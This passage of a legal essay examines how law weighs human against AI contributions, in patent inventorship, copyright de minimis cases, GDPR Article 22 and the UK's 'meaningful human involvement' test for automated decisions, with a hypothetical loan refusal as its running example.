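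The Office withdrew all of this in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI to laboratory equipment and applies the Pannu factors only between humans. If one person works with an AI system, there is no joint inventorship to analyse, and the only test is whether that person conceived the invention. If two people use AI together, examiners apply the Pannu factors to those two people.

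Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a coating that stays flexible at −60 °C. The system returns a formula with three ingredients, and the chemist makes the coating and finds that it works. Under the 2024 guidance, an examiner who knew this could have rejected the claim, because the chemist had only posed a problem and tested the answer. Under the 2025 guidance, the result depends on what counts as conceiving the coating. The chemist knew every detail of the formula after reading it, but before that had only a goal, which is not enough. The USPTO says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools of the human who conceived the invention, but it does not say whether a person can conceive an invention by reading about it. A human colleague who supplied the same formula would have been the inventor.

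On paper, the newer test is harder to meet in one way. If the chemist had chosen two of the ingredients and the system had supplied the third, the chemist's contribution would probably have been significant enough under the 2024 test. The 2025 test requires a sole inventor to have conceived the complete invention, including the third ingredient.

In practice, the 2025 guidance is probably easier on applicants. The Office presumes that the people named on an application are its true inventors. It tells examiners to reject applications that name an AI system, but does not tell them to find out how much of the work the system did. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administrations and describe examiners as taking a more flexible view of the same case law. Since neither version of the guidance binds the courts, a competitor could still argue that no human conceived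 a patented invention.

The November 2025 guidance was still current in March 2026, when Garg and Chagoya Cortés advised companies on how to work with it in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (2026). That June, PYMNTS reported in *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) that AI agents were starting to produce inventions faster than patent offices could define who owned them. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) wants buyers to treat doubt about attribution as a separate risk and price it into AI-assisted inventions. A buyer can pay 30% less for a patent that looks doubtful, even though the patent will ultimately be either valid or invalid.

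### When one contributor cannot own anything

These cases offer two models for deciding what a contributor is legally entitled to. Both require a person to pass a threshold first. American law then usually gives everyone who passes an equal share, while an English court can base each person's share on what they did.

| Contribution of the lesser of two authors | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
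|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% |

Neither model works if the other contributor is an AI system. Suppose a novelist contributes 20% of a text and a system contributes the rest. Equal shares would leave half of the copyright without an owner, and proportional shares would leave 80% without one. Kogan's 20% had a clear meaning because Martin owned the other 80% and could sell it, pay her and be sued. If nobody owned the 80%, nobody could license it or defend it in court.

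The public could not simply take the ownerless part either. Ipso Jure (2021), a legal blog, recounts how the judge compared inseparable contributions to purple paint. Once one person's red has mixed with another's blue, nobody can use the blue alone. A legislature could cut the novelist's damages by 80%, but that would create a new kind of right rather than joint ownership.

The law therefore has to deal with the machine's contribution in some other way. The Patent Office currently gives the human inventor the whole patent or none of it. The Copyright Office protects only the human parts of a work, which it can do only when it can distinguish them from the rest.

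Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that human and machine contributions often cannot be separated, because an AI agent adapts to what the user writes and the user reacts to what the agent produces. They conclude that the law may have to treat the two kinds of contribution as equivalent, for purely practical reasons. *Martin v Kogan* weakens that argument, because the judge, Meade J, could not separate the two writers' contributions either but still put a figure on them. A log of prompts and outputs might even be better evidence than the memories of two people whose relationship had ended. However, even a perfect measurement of the human share would leave the machine's share without an owner.

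Duties cannot be divided in this way either. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan and its employee contributed 20% of the decision, the software cannot pay 80% of the compensation or explain the refusal to the applicant. The bank is responsible for the whole refusal, however small the employee's share was.

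## Contributions too small to count

If a bank employee adds almost nothing to a refusal, a court may disregard the contribution. Lawyers call contributions this small *de minimis*, from the Latin maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles").

Courts use the maxim for different purposes. One is to save time, as when a judge throws out a claim for a few pence because hearing it would cost thousands of pounds. Another is to excuse a harmless breach. If a bank must answer a complaint by noon and answers at one minute past, a judge may overlook the breach. The maxim can also mark the lower edge of a concept. If an employee's only part in a refusal was to put the letter in an envelope, the bank has no breach to excuse, but the employee did too little to count as involved in the decision.

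Only this last use helps with the one-second click. The click is trivial, but the applicant may lose a house because of the refusal, so a court could hardly call the dispute a waste of time or the refusal harmless. The maxim normally protects a defendant whose wrong was tiny, but here it works against the bank, because ignoring the click takes away its defence that a person was involved.

### Seconds on screen

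Courts have applied the doctrine to measured amounts in copyright cases. The artist Faith Ringgold made a quilt that combined a painting of a church picnic with a handwritten story, and a museum sold posters of it for $20. The makers of *ROC*, a television comedy, hung one in a church hall on their set without asking her. Parts of the poster appeared in nine shots of 1.86 to 4.16 seconds each, for a total of 26.75 seconds.

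In *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), the broadcasters argued that their use of a poster was de minimis, or too small to count. The Second Circuit disagreed. At least 80% of the poster was visible in the longest shot, slightly out of focus, and the briefer shots reinforced the effect. The broadcasters said that viewers could make out only a vague painting with black people in it, which the court compared to saying that a videotape of the Mona Lisa shows only a woman with a wry smile. The court sent the case back for a fresh look at fair use, the defence that allows some unlicensed copying after a court weighs several factors.

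The Second Circuit also separated two meanings of de minimis. The term can describe a technical violation too trivial for legal consequences, such as putting a copy of a magazine cartoon on the refrigerator. It can also describe copying too insubstantial to infringe copyright at all, as an earlier court had found when 30 characters were copied from 50 pages of source code. The court did not want the concept used within fair use, where the amount copied is one factor, measured on a continuous scale with no cut-off.

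The court looked at the royalties that American public broadcasters pay for pictures to gauge scale. Broadcasters pay one rate for showing a picture full-screen for more than three seconds and a lower "background" rate for anything less. The court inferred from this that even background use normally requires payment. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the background rate has no minimum, so it would cover even the briefest glimpse.

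Longer appearances have counted as trivial. Jorge Antonio Sandoval's photographs were on an apartment wall for about 90 seconds of the film *Seven*, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and his claim failed. LexPlug's case summary, *Sandoval v. New Line Cinema*, explains that the pictures were too distant, dark and blurred for an ordinary viewer to identify, so repeated shots had no cumulative effect. Out-Law News' *TV ad's incidental use of copyright work did not infringe* describes an artist who lost a claim over two medical illustrations that appeared behind a man in a dentist's chair for 10.6 and 7.3 seconds.

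JD Supra's *A Copyright Fable* explains that no rule lets film-makers use any work they like for up to seven seconds, though some believe one does. Such a rule would have allowed each individual shot of Ringgold's poster but neither of the dental illustrations, which the court excused.

### Six seconds of flute and a quarter-second of horns

In 1992 the Beastie Boys sampled the first six seconds of "Choir", by the jazz flautist James Newton, copying the sound directly from his recording into their own. They paid $1,000 for a licence to use the recording but had none for the composition, which has its own copyright. The court therefore had to disregard Newton's distinctive playing and consider only what he had written down for those six seconds, which was three sung notes over a held flute note.

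In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the Beastie Boys' use of Newton's composition was de minimis. The sample was about 2% of the four-and-a-half-minute recording, its notes were no more important than the rest of the piece, and an average audience would not have recognised Newton's work as a composer in it. The Beastie Boys had repeated the sample more than forty times, but the court considered that irrelevant because it measured the sample against Newton's work, not theirs. Otherwise, copying an entire three-minute song into a five-hour soundtrack would count as a use of only 1%.

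The choice of comparison matters as much for the loan. If the software takes a fifth of a second to score an application, the employee's one-second click accounts for five sixths of the time spent on the decision. The same click takes less than 0.2% as long as a 600-second review. The second comparison is the sensible one because the employee is there to review the application, but we cannot tell that from the times alone.

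American courts disagree about whether the exception applies to sound recordings. *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) concerned a rap song that used two seconds of guitar from a George Clinton recording, lowered in pitch and looped. The Sixth Circuit held that any sampling of a recording needs permission.

The Sixth Circuit's main argument came from the Copyright Act, under which the owner of a recording cannot stop someone from making an imitation that consists "entirely" of newly recorded sounds. The court inferred that the owner can stop any recording that contains even a little of the original. It added that a musician can always replay a guitar riff in the studio, which keeps the price of a licence down, and that nobody samples by accident. A simple rule would also save judges' time, since the trial court had split a single complaint into 476 cases, including this one, but the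 Sixth Circuit denied that this was its motive.

Eleven years later, in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit refused to follow it. The owner of a recording called "Love Break" claimed that Madonna's producer, Shep Pettibone, had copied a 0.23-second burst of horns from it into "Vogue". The defendants denied copying anything, but the court assumed for the appeal that Pettibone had taken the horns, raised their pitch, shortened them and added effects. It held that an average audience would not recognise them. Even the owner's expert had at first been wrong about which horns Pettibone had copied.

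The court also attacked the reasoning in *Bridgeport*. Rain makes grass wet, but grass can be wet without rain because someone may have watered it. In the same way, a law that excludes wholly new recordings from the owner's rights does not thereby give the owner rights over every other recording. This seems logically right, though one of the three judges dissented and preferred the earlier rule. Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* reports that the Supreme Court had not resolved the conflict as of 2026.

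*VMG Salsoul* is less convincing where the court points out that the horns appear only five or six times in "Vogue", compared with dozens of appearances for Newton's notes. *Newton* had said that such repetition was irrelevant. (Susan Graber, the judge who wrote the later opinion, had dissented in the earlier case.)

In *Bridgeport*, the court also reasoned that even a tiny sample must be worth something, or the musician would not have bothered to take it. The same reasoning would not show that a bank employee's click is a real contribution to a decision, even though the bank pays someone to make it. The bank may be paying to keep its decisions out of the "automated" category, and the click can do that without adding any judgement.

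### Market shares and unpaid minutes

EU competition law has a numerical version of the doctrine. The EU treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but only if the effect is appreciable. In a 2014 notice, the European Commission set market-share limits below which it considers an agreement too minor to matter. The limit is a combined 10% for firms that compete with each other and 15% each for firms that do not.

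Companies can check these numbers before they sign an agreement, which nobody can do with the "average audience". However, the limits only set a safe area and do not define what is appreciable. For example, an agreement between two firms that do not compete and hold 16% each may still be harmless. Competitors who fix prices get no protection, however small they are.

The Commission also takes into account small effects that add up. If one brewery signs exclusive contracts with a few pubs, a new brewery can sell its beer elsewhere, but if every brewery does so, the newcomer may have nowhere to sell it. Where parallel agreements shut out competitors in this way, the limit falls to 5%.

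An American wage case raised the same difficulty for a single worker. Douglas Troester was a shift supervisor at Starbucks in California. According to Midpage's *Troester v. Starbucks Corporation*, the company's software required him to clock out before he ran the store's closing procedure. He then worked another four to ten minutes unpaid each day, which included walking colleagues to their cars. Most federal courts treat up to ten minutes of work as de minimis, according to Alston & Bird's *California Tosses De Minimis* (2018), a law firm's account of the case. A federal trial court therefore ruled for Starbucks, reasoning that such short periods were hard to record.

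Over 17 months, the extra minutes Starbucks required came to 12 hours and 50 minutes, worth $102.67 at $8 an hour. National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Rejects FLSA's De Minimis Doctrine* quotes the court's observation that this would buy a week of groceries or a month of bus fares. In *Troester v. Starbucks Corporation* (2018), the court held that California's wage laws had not adopted the federal de minimis doctrine, which can excuse employers from paying for very small amounts of time. It did not decide whether state law might ever excuse an employer in this way, but it held that Starbucks could not rely on the doctrine when it regularly required the extra minutes.

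The federal approach differs from California's mainly in that it looks at the time lost in each shift, where ten minutes is a small part. California looks at the total, which here is almost thirteen hours, more than a full day's work. California's approach is better here because the same person lost all of that time and the employer could foresee the loss.

### A floor for the machine's share

Most rules about human involvement set a minimum for the person's contribution, but the U.S. Copyright Office also sets one for the machine's. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated content in a work and briefly explain what the human author contributed.

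The Office explained the lower limit of this duty in a webinar that June, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). Applicants need to disclose AI-generated material only if the amount is "appreciable", meaning that the material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. Material that would not qualify is de minimis.

One official, Erik Bertin, illustrated this with a picture of a car and a deer in a forest. If he had made the car and the deer but an AI system had made the forest, he would have to disclose the forest. If he had made everything and used AI only to sharpen the image or change the background from green to blue, he would normally not have to disclose anything.

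The Office has in effect applied its originality threshold for people to AI material. Since that threshold is very low, AI material needs little originality before it must be disclosed. The Office also judges the AI material by itself, whatever its share of the work. An AI-written poem on one page of a 500-page novel would have to be disclosed, although it is a much smaller share of the novel than Newton's notes were of "Choir".

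The limit is low, but a novelist who crosses it does not usually lose the copyright in the whole book. The U.S. Copyright Office usually asks only for a brief general statement and then registers the human parts. An applicant risks more by refusing to give up the claim to the AI-generated part, as Jason Allen did with his prize-winning Midjourney image.

### The loan in both directions

Each kind of minimum settles some loan refusals. Suppose the software recommends a refusal and the employee confirms it after one second. If a court ignores the click, only the software's work remains, so the decision is automated. Now suppose the employee reads the payslips for 600 seconds without any recommendation, decides to refuse and writes the letter, and the software corrects two spelling mistakes. If the court ignores the corrections, the decision is human. (Some statutes on automated decisions work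 in this second direction, because they cover only systems that materially influence the outcome.)

| How the bank reaches the refusal | Employee's part | Software's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee confirms a recommendation after one second | Trivial | Substantial | Automated |
| Employee checks one figure for 40 seconds, then confirms | Small | Substantial | Undecided |
| Employee studies the file and the recommendation for 600 seconds | Substantial | Substantial | Undecided |
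| Employee decides alone and software corrects the spelling | Substantial | Trivial | Human |

The doctrine leaves the two middle rows open because neither contribution is small enough to ignore, and these rows cover a wide range. If a legislature could measure shares of a decision and disregarded anything below 5%, the doctrine would not settle any case in which the person's share was between 5% and 95%.

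A binary rule must still classify these cases, and the classification depends on the rule's wording. If the rule covers decisions that are "solely automated", both middle rows fall outside it once the employee's part is more than trivial. If the rule reserves some benefit for decisions made "solely by a person", the same two rows fail that test too. The bank could truthfully say that a refusal was neither solely automated nor solely human. A word such as "meaningful" can move the line by requiring more of the employee than a contribution barely above trivial, but the outcome then depends on that word rather than on the de minimis doctrine.

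### Many small steps

One weakness of the second direction is that a machine can take many trivial steps. Suppose that before the employee opens a loan file, the software moves it to a queue marked "higher risk", highlights a missed payment from four years ago, puts the payslips behind a second tab and preselects the "refuse" button. The software never recommends anything. The employee reads the file and decides, and the bank can fairly describe each feature as a minor convenience.

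Suppose there are ten such features, and the employee would have refused this kind of applicant 30% of the time without them. Suppose also that each feature multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.3. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and after ten features they are

0.43 × 1.3^10 ≈ 5.9

which is a refusal rate of about 86%. No single feature raises the rate by more than seven percentage points. A court that examined them one at a time might dismiss all ten as de minimis and conclude that a person had made the decision, although the software had turned a probable loan into a probable refusal.

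This resembles the sorites argument about removing one second at a time from a review, but it is easier to answer because nobody has to find the step at which the features begin to matter. The court can consider the features together and ask how often employees would refuse without them. The bank could find out by giving some employees plain files and comparing the results. The practical obstacle is that several suppliers may have provided the features, and each can truthfully say that its own product makes little difference.

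The Copyright Office's test is open to the same problem. An artist might use AI to sharpen a picture, recolour the sky, straighten a wall and soften a shadow. If the artist tests each edit separately, there may be nothing to disclose. But fifty such edits together might well be original enough for copyright if a person had made them, since copyright can protect a creative arrangement of elements that are too slight to protect individually.

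Adding up small contributions is not always right. An employee who clicks through 600 refusals at one a second spends ten minutes on them, as long as one careful review, but none of the 600 applicants has had a review. The seconds spent on different applicants should not be added together, for much the same reason that repeated shots of Sandoval's unrecognisable photographs were not. The ten software features can be counted together because they all bear on the same applicant, just as Troester's unpaid minutes all came out of the same person's wages.

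## When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) sets out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan counts as a significant effect, so disputes about loans are usually about the first two conditions.

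Rijo traces the idea of restricting solely automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour. An EU directive of 1995 extended the principle to decisions in general, and the GDPR's version has applied since May 2018.

If "solely" is read literally, Article 22 does not cover a refusal that needs one click from an employee, because the software did not produce it alone. An employee who clicked once a second could confirm 3,600 refusals an hour, and Article 22 would protect none of those applicants.

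European regulators rejected this reading. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines that human involvement had to be meaningful and more than a token gesture. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. An employee whose contribution is only slightly more than de minimis would not meet this standard.

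Under the literal reading, a decision stops being solely automated as soon as a person clicks a button. That threshold is sharp, but any bank that could afford a clerk to do the clicking could leave its customers unprotected. Regulators were right to replace it with a requirement that human involvement be "meaningful", even though the word is vague.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early attempt by the ICO to give practical guidance on when a decision counts as solely automated. Organisations were to look for reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions might count as solely automated. Routine agreement alone was not enough. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

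### Credit scores and the *SCHUFA* ruling

The regulators' test concerns the person at the end of the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice looked at an earlier stage, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make their payments.

A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the report. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

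The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score to applicants because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

Suppose an agency gives a loan applicant 30 points out of 100, and the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 40. Before the ruling, the argument would have been about how carefully the bank's employee read the file. Now the agency's software may already have made the decision when it produced the score. If so, the agency needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The employee's later review doesn't make the score less automated, so it matters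 only if it leads the bank to rely on the score less.

Oddly, this makes the agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. If it sends the same score of 30 points to two banks, and one refuses automatically while the other treats the score as a minor factor in a long interview, the calculation is an automated decision in the first case but not in the second, and the agency may have no way of knowing which case applies.

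"Draws strongly" is also vague. The Court did not have to decide how much reliance is enough, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank that refused 60% of low scorers would be harder to classify. The Court's test concerns how far the bank relied on the score, and even a refusal rate of 97% is not conclusive evidence of that, since an employee who never saw the score might refuse the same people after reading their bank statements.

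The reasoning applies less easily to a score that a bank calculates itself, because the applicant can get an explanation of both the score and the refusal from the bank. For such a bank, the main issue is still the employee's review.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with the secrecy that SCHUFA had relied on. According to Rijo, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or court concerned rather than refuse to answer. Neither ruling binds courts in the UK, which had left the EU by then, though British judges may take them into account.

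### Uber and Ola drivers

Courts in Amsterdam have had to decide whether a company's human review was only a token step. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, which a specialist team then investigated. In 2021 the district court accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion, because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic.

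The two courts seem to have disagreed more about how much Uber had to prove than about the meaning of "solely". Under the appeal court's approach, a company that says its team reviews every case needs evidence of what the team did, even if the claim is true.

The drivers' case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was easier. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classed as invalid, and no employee took part. The district court held that these deductions were solely automated.

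The large fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in 2026 came from a separate investigation. It followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Some of the deactivations were temporary, but the European Data Protection Board notes that drivers lost their income from Uber during them. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, who said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The timing matters because a driver who has already lost a week's income cannot get that week of work back through a later review.

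### The UK test, criterion by criterion

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new Article 22A writes the regulators' reading into the statute, so a decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO regards this as clarifying what its guidance already said.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 lists five things that a person should do or have every time they make a decision about someone. The list is not exhaustive.

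**The person must be able to change the result.** An employee whose screen offers only "confirm" and "pause" fails this criterion, because neither button lets them grant a loan.

The person must also have **authority**, meaning the discretion to alter the decision. Authority overlaps with ability, but a person can have one without the other. If the screen has a "grant loan" button but the bank's policy forbids junior staff to press it, a junior employee has the ability without the authority.

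**Understanding.** The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The law firm Slaughter and May sees this greater emphasis on the reviewer's capacity as new in the draft. Read strictly, the standard would be hard to meet for Herbert, the HR executive who could not see the reasoning of the hiring system he relied on, and for most people who work with a complex scoring model. The ICO acknowledges part of this problem, warning that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully.

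The person involved should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager looks at the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but it doesn't say how long the manager should look at the data or what would have led the manager to decide against a warning.

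A person has to review the decision before the organisation applies it, while the reviewer can still change the outcome. Someone who is on the loop rather than in it can sometimes meet this requirement. For example, if refusal letters go out at five o'clock unless an employee stops them, the employee can still be meaningfully involved by properly reviewing every letter before then.

Occasional spot checks can provide meaningful human involvement only in the decisions they cover. If the bank's staff carefully review one refusal in 20, that refusal has meaningful human involvement and the other 19 are solely automated, even though the same software and staff handle all 20.

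People who receive a solely automated decision can ask for human intervention. The ICO has quoted European guidance that the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", which is much the same as what meaningful involvement requires. But this later review is a remedy, and the original decision still counts as solely automated.

The ICO's report on recruitment reduces the test to one "critical question" of whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision and has the authority and competence to alter it, or simply applies the system's output without meaningful consideration. Both can be true at once. A well-trained employee with full authority who approves the output after one second could have changed the decision but applied the output without thinking. The draft guidance handles this case better because it requires the person to assess the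 decision as well as be able to change it.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the previous version remains available until the new one replaces it (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice should follow, because regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare one (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The five criteria could therefore still change, but the word "meaningful" is in the Act and only Parliament can remove it.

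### Whether a person who follows the output escapes the rule

EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, told the ICO that the scope of the guidance leaves "a massive loophole". It fears that the safeguards will not apply when a person acts solely on the system's conclusion, so a company could avoid them by having someone press a button while the system makes all the decisions that matter.

The draft criteria already address cases where a person simply follows the system's output. An employee who clicks after one second has not assessed the decision or taken the applicant's data into account, however much authority the employee has. The ICO treats such decisions as solely automated, as it did with recruiters who rejected low-scoring candidates at a glance, so on paper they remain within the rule.

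EPIC's worry is more serious when the employee does a little more. Suppose the bank trains its staff, authorises them to grant loans and has them keep each file open for 40 seconds. Before confirming a refusal, they tick boxes to say that they considered the applicant's income and debts. They agree with the software 500 times out of 500. The bank now has some evidence for every criterion. The software may have been right every time, and nobody outside the bank can tell whether the employees considered the applications or only ticked the boxes.

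If the regulator accepts the bank's records, the applicants lose the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO says employers may either provide meaningful involvement or apply the safeguards. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards will look for the cheapest review that qualifies. Someone who gets that review could have fewer rights than someone refused by software alone.

Official figures suggest that this matters for many decisions. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and about 10% of the large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement.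 That inference looks too generous, since the ICO's own work on recruitment found that most employers who described their systems this way were wrong.

The same assessment cites a survey in which 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. The legal status of the other 98% depends largely on what the people involved do.

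### What the label leads to in Britain and the EU

The UK and the EU now differ more in the rules for solely automated decisions than in the tests for identifying them. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the British reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank may let software refuse loans if it applies the safeguards and does not use especially sensitive data, such as health records, which are subject to stricter conditions. A bank in the EU may let software refuse loans only under one of the three exceptions to the prohibition.

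A right to challenge a decision puts more of the work on the applicant. EPIC points out that people who contest a decision have to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. By then, some decisions can no longer be reversed because an employer has given the job to someone else.

The EU has considered moving in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal mainly concerned what follows when a decision counts as "solely automated", and would not have changed how much a person must do to keep a decision out of that category.

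Member states were unenthusiastic about the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes. The preamble to a later draft stated that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

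The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that talks between the institutions could start once the European Parliament had settled its own position (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 keeps its original wording until the institutions agree on a new text.

### Tests that measure the machine's part

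Article 22 and its British successor classify a decision by what the person did, while other laws classify it by what the machine did, so the same refusal can be classified differently depending on which law applies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, check for departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory tasks. Software that sorts scanned payslips into folders could qualify.

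The bank's scoring system could not use this exception, because under the same article a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and credit scoring is profiling. This holds even if the bank's staff often disagree with the score. The AI Act's test applies to a system and its intended purpose, whereas Article 22 applies to individual decisions. An employee who reads one file carefully can therefore change whether that refusal counts as solely automated under Article 22, but not how the software is classified under the AI Act.

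California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and the duties will apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so a system's share of the work doesn't determine whether it is covered. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to the British test.

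An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. That draft would have covered a decision by a careful employee who gave the software's recommendation a lot of weight, but the final rules do not.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in May 2024, covered systems that made an important decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. The Act defined a substantial factor broadly, as anything an AI system generates that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. A recommendation could meet that definition even if an employee rejected it, because it might have changed the result. The legislature later postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026.

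Under the two states' definitions, "substantially replace" therefore covers less than its everyday meaning suggests, and "substantial factor" covered more.

### The loan under each test

The table applies the tests to four loan refusals. In each, the employee has the training and authority to grant the loan. The software recommends a refusal in the first three and only corrects the spelling of the letter in the last. The second row assumes that an outside agency supplied a score, and covers whether that score is itself an automated decision. The table omits exemptions, some of which would take many lenders or their data outside the two American laws.

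| Test | 1-second click | 40 seconds, one figure checked | 600-second review | Spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |
| *SCHUFA*, for the agency's score | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on reliance | Not covered |
| UK Article 22A | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, "substantially replace" | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered |
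| Colorado's 2024 Act, "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, high-risk system | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

All the tests give the same result for the click and for the spelling. Their results differ most for the 600-second review, where the employee and the software both contribute a lot. That refusal falls outside the rules under a test of the employee's contribution but within them under a test of the software's.

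Each approach suits a different purpose. A careful review is enough to make sure that somebody considered the applicant, but it may not help much in catching faults in the software. Suppose the system recommends refusal for 35% of applicants from one ethnic group and 30% of equally solvent applicants from another. No single file would reveal this difference, so an employee could spend ten minutes on each one and never notice it. Someone has to test the system across thousands of cases, and a law that exempts the bank because its staff review files carefully gives it no reason to run those tests.

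### Oversight as a duty

The human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act is easy to confuse with these tests. The tests determine whether a set of rules applies at all. Article 14 applies only to systems that already count as high-risk, and good oversight does not remove the other duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's duties on high-risk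 systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Much of the AI Act's requirement for human oversight resembles the ICO's criteria, since both mention understanding and the power to change the result. But if a bank's staff meet the ICO's criteria, the UK rules on automated decisions no longer apply to its refusals, whereas overseeing a high-risk system well only fulfils a duty the bank already has under the AI Act.

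Article 14 also places duties mainly on whoever builds the system. A supplier could comply by giving the bank a clear display of the reasons for each recommendation, a warning about automation bias and a prominent button for reversing the result. Even if the bank's employee then confirms every refusal after one second, the supplier may have fully met its duty. A separate article requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time for reading a file.

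## Human control over autonomous weapons

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy. The group wanted international law to require such control over each attack, and left governments to work out how much control was enough.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described in more detail what "meaningful human control" requires in a 2016 briefing paper for UN talks. They began with two cases they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a weapon uses force without any human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening. Roff and Moyes treated "meaningful" as a threshold above both. To meet it, people need predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the chance to act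 in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result. If "meaningful" were replaced with "sufficient" or "appropriate", people would still have to work out where that threshold lies.

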